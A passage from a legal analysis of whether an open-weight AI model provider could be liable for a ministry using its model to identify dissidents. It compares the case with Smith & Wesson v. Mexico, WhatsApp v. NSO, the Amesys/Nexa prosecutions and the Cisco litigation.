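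In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers over cartel violence. A federal statute shields gun makers from most such suits, so Mexico had to show that the companies had aided illegal sales. It alleged that they knew some dealers were supplying traffickers, kept selling anyway and designed guns that appealed to cartels. The Court again ruled unanimously for the companies, because Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales they had assisted. The companies sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and law-abiding customers bought the same designs.

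The Court contrasted the gun makers with a drug company it had ruled against in 1943. That company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than any normal practice would need, and had used discounts to encourage him to buy more.

Heron's provider resembles the gun makers, except that it earns nothing from the ministry. It offers the model to everyone on the same terms, and the contractor got its copy from an independent modifier. A report that some police forces use open models gives the provider only general knowledge, and such knowledge did not make Twitter or the gun makers accomplices.

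Both decisions interpret federal statutes, so a state court applying its own tort law need not follow them exactly. In California, a defendant can be liable for aiding a wrong if it actually knew of that specific wrong and substantially assisted it. A provider that had received proof of the ministry's arrests and then released a much better model in the victims' language would be at greater risk of liability under that test. It could still argue that it gave the ministry only what it gave the public. The California test is narrower than the OECD standard for contribution.

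### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

Cisco's alleged victims have waited 15 years without a trial, but WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Meta, has won a judgment against the spyware company NSO Group. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp to attack about 1,400 users with Pegasus, a program that can take over a phone, and WhatsApp sued that October. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were governments, but the Ninth Circuit rejected that defence in 2021, as Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group* recounts.

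The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) summarises WhatsApp's claims that NSO had broken federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. These claims didn't require WhatsApp to prove that NSO was complicit in anyone's persecution. Because the attacks passed through WhatsApp's own systems, the company was itself a victim and could investigate them. The district court found NSO liable in late 2024.

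A jury then awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $4 million and banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) puts the final judgment at $4,447,190. MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) reports that NSO appealed and was still filing arguments in August 2026.

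WhatsApp has since tried and failed to enforce the ban. It accused NSO of new attacks, but in October 2026 the judge found its evidence insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). WhatsApp had relied on one investigator's testimony and chosen to limit the detail it disclosed.

People whose phones NSO's customers infected have fared worse in court. Journalists from the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro sued NSO in California in 2022 over at least 226 attacks. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign", but an appeals court sent it back for reconsideration. The district court dismissed it again on 30 September 2026. The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in California but failed to persuade the court that it had jurisdiction, according to Smalley's *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists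 targeted with Pegasus* (2026). They plan to appeal, according to *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* (2026), a statement from the Knight Institute, which represents them.

WhatsApp's legal approach would not work against Heron's provider, because the provider has not broken into any systems. A social network might sue the contractor for collecting its users' posts, but such a claim can fail when the posts are public, as X found in 2024. Even a successful suit would compensate the network, not the jailed teacher.

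### Amesys and Nexa

Victims can pursue suppliers under French criminal law. In 2007, the French company Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting internet traffic. The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and the French League for Human Rights filed a criminal complaint in October 2011, accusing Amesys of complicity in torture.

Prosecutors saw too little reason to investigate Amesys. An investigating judge opened a case anyway in May 2012, and an appeal court let it continue, according to TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives*. Five Libyan victims then joined the proceedings. In an American civil suit, by contrast, victims have to build the case themselves.

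The two groups filed another complaint in 2017 over surveillance equipment sold to Egypt in 2014. FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya* describes the seller, Nexa Technologies, as the same company under a new name. In June 2021 investigating judges indicted executives of both companies. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt & Libya* reports that the inquiry has also extended to sales to Saudi Arabia.

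FIDH's *France* (2022) reports that in November 2022 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the indictments of Amesys and its executives but cancelled those of two employees. An indictment in France means that judges have found serious or consistent evidence, which is well short of a conviction. The Libyan case had taken 11 years to reach that stage. The Egyptian case is harder to follow from public sources, and its status may have changed since the 2021 indictments.

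French law may also require less proof of intent. France's highest court held in 2021 that an accomplice to crimes against humanity must know of the crimes but need not share the perpetrators' aims. The case concerned payments that the cement company Lafarge had allegedly made to armed groups in Syria. The ruling would help a prosecutor against a company that sold a tailored system purely for profit, but much less against a provider that didn't know the ministry had its model.

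### Publishing, advising and selling a tailored model

Four facts in the Ninth Circuit's account most strongly suggested that Cisco was an accomplice. The table compares them with three things Heron's provider might do. Here, "advising" means that the provider's staff help the ministry run the public model without changing the weights.

| Fact | Cisco, as alleged | Publishing weights | Advising a ministry | Selling a tailored model |
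|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | Falun Gong signatures | None | Some, if staff help to write the prompt | Training examples of critics' posts |
| Continuing service | Upgrades, maintenance and police training | New versions for everyone | For as long as the advice lasts | Often retraining and support |
| Knowledge of a victim group | Internal files named Falun Gong | General, unless someone reports a case | Depends on what the ministry asks | Usually clear from the order |
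| Intent | Promises to serve the persecution | No sign of it | Possible, if staff know the aim | Easy to infer from the design |

Customisation is the clearest difference between these cases. Cisco's signatures were useful for finding one group of people, as a model trained on posts by members of a banned party would be. An adviser who helps the ministry write a prompt for spotting party members has also customised the system, even though Heron's weights are unchanged. A published classifier with a ready-made label for dissent is harder to categorise because the provider offers it to everyone. After *Smith & Wesson*, an American court would probably want evidence that the provider had helped a particular abuser.

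Releasing a new public version of Heron is also a weak form of continuing service, since the provider does nothing special for the ministry. Cisco, by contrast, allegedly sent the police upgrades containing new signatures. A provider that retrained a tailored model every month to keep up with critics' new slang would be doing much the same.

A provider's knowledge of abuse matters more when the provider is also giving help specifically to the abuser. If a Uyghur organisation sends the provider proof that a ministry is using Heron to find Uyghur activists, the provider knows who the victims are as well as Cisco allegedly did. If it has only published the model, it is still largely protected under *Taamneh*. If its engineers are advising that ministry and continue after the proof arrives, they are knowingly assisting the abuse.

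Intent is the hardest of the four to prove because companies seldom write that they want to help with torture, but a court can infer it from what they built and promised. Cisco's alleged marketing was unusually damaging because it used the persecutors' language. If an engineer at a model provider wrote in an email that the new version "finds 30% more separatists", that could similarly damage the provider's defence.

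The provider's help must also have made a substantial difference. The Ninth Circuit stressed that China could not build the Golden Shield alone, so the marginal-effect argument would help Heron's provider in court if the ministry had good substitutes.

### What a claimant would have to prove

The teacher would need evidence for each link between the provider and the beating: that the dashboard ran on Heron, that it flagged the teacher's posts, that the flag led to the arrest, and that the provider had knowingly helped. In an American court, the teacher would need much of this early, because a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible before the claimant can normally demand the company's documents.

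The plaintiffs who sued Cisco had evidence from an alleged presentation, marketing brochures and a statement from a former Office 610 agent. The Libyan revolution contributed much to the case against Amesys, because it allowed journalists to find the company's manuals in an abandoned monitoring centre in Tripoli in 2011. Spyware can leave traces on a victim's phone that investigators can examine.

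A local copy of Heron leaves the teacher with no such evidence. It reads the teacher's public posts, so nothing happens on the teacher's phone or account. The prompt, the flag and any logs are on the ministry's server, and the police can say that a neighbour informed on the teacher. Even if a court ordered the provider to hand over all its documents, the teacher might still be unable to show that Heron was involved.

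Tailoring a model would leave more records, including a contract, invoices, emails about what the ministry wanted and perhaps the training examples. An employee could leak them, and a French investigating judge could order a search of the provider's offices. Advice leaves fewer records, especially if staff give it by telephone, but the provider will usually at least know whom it advised.
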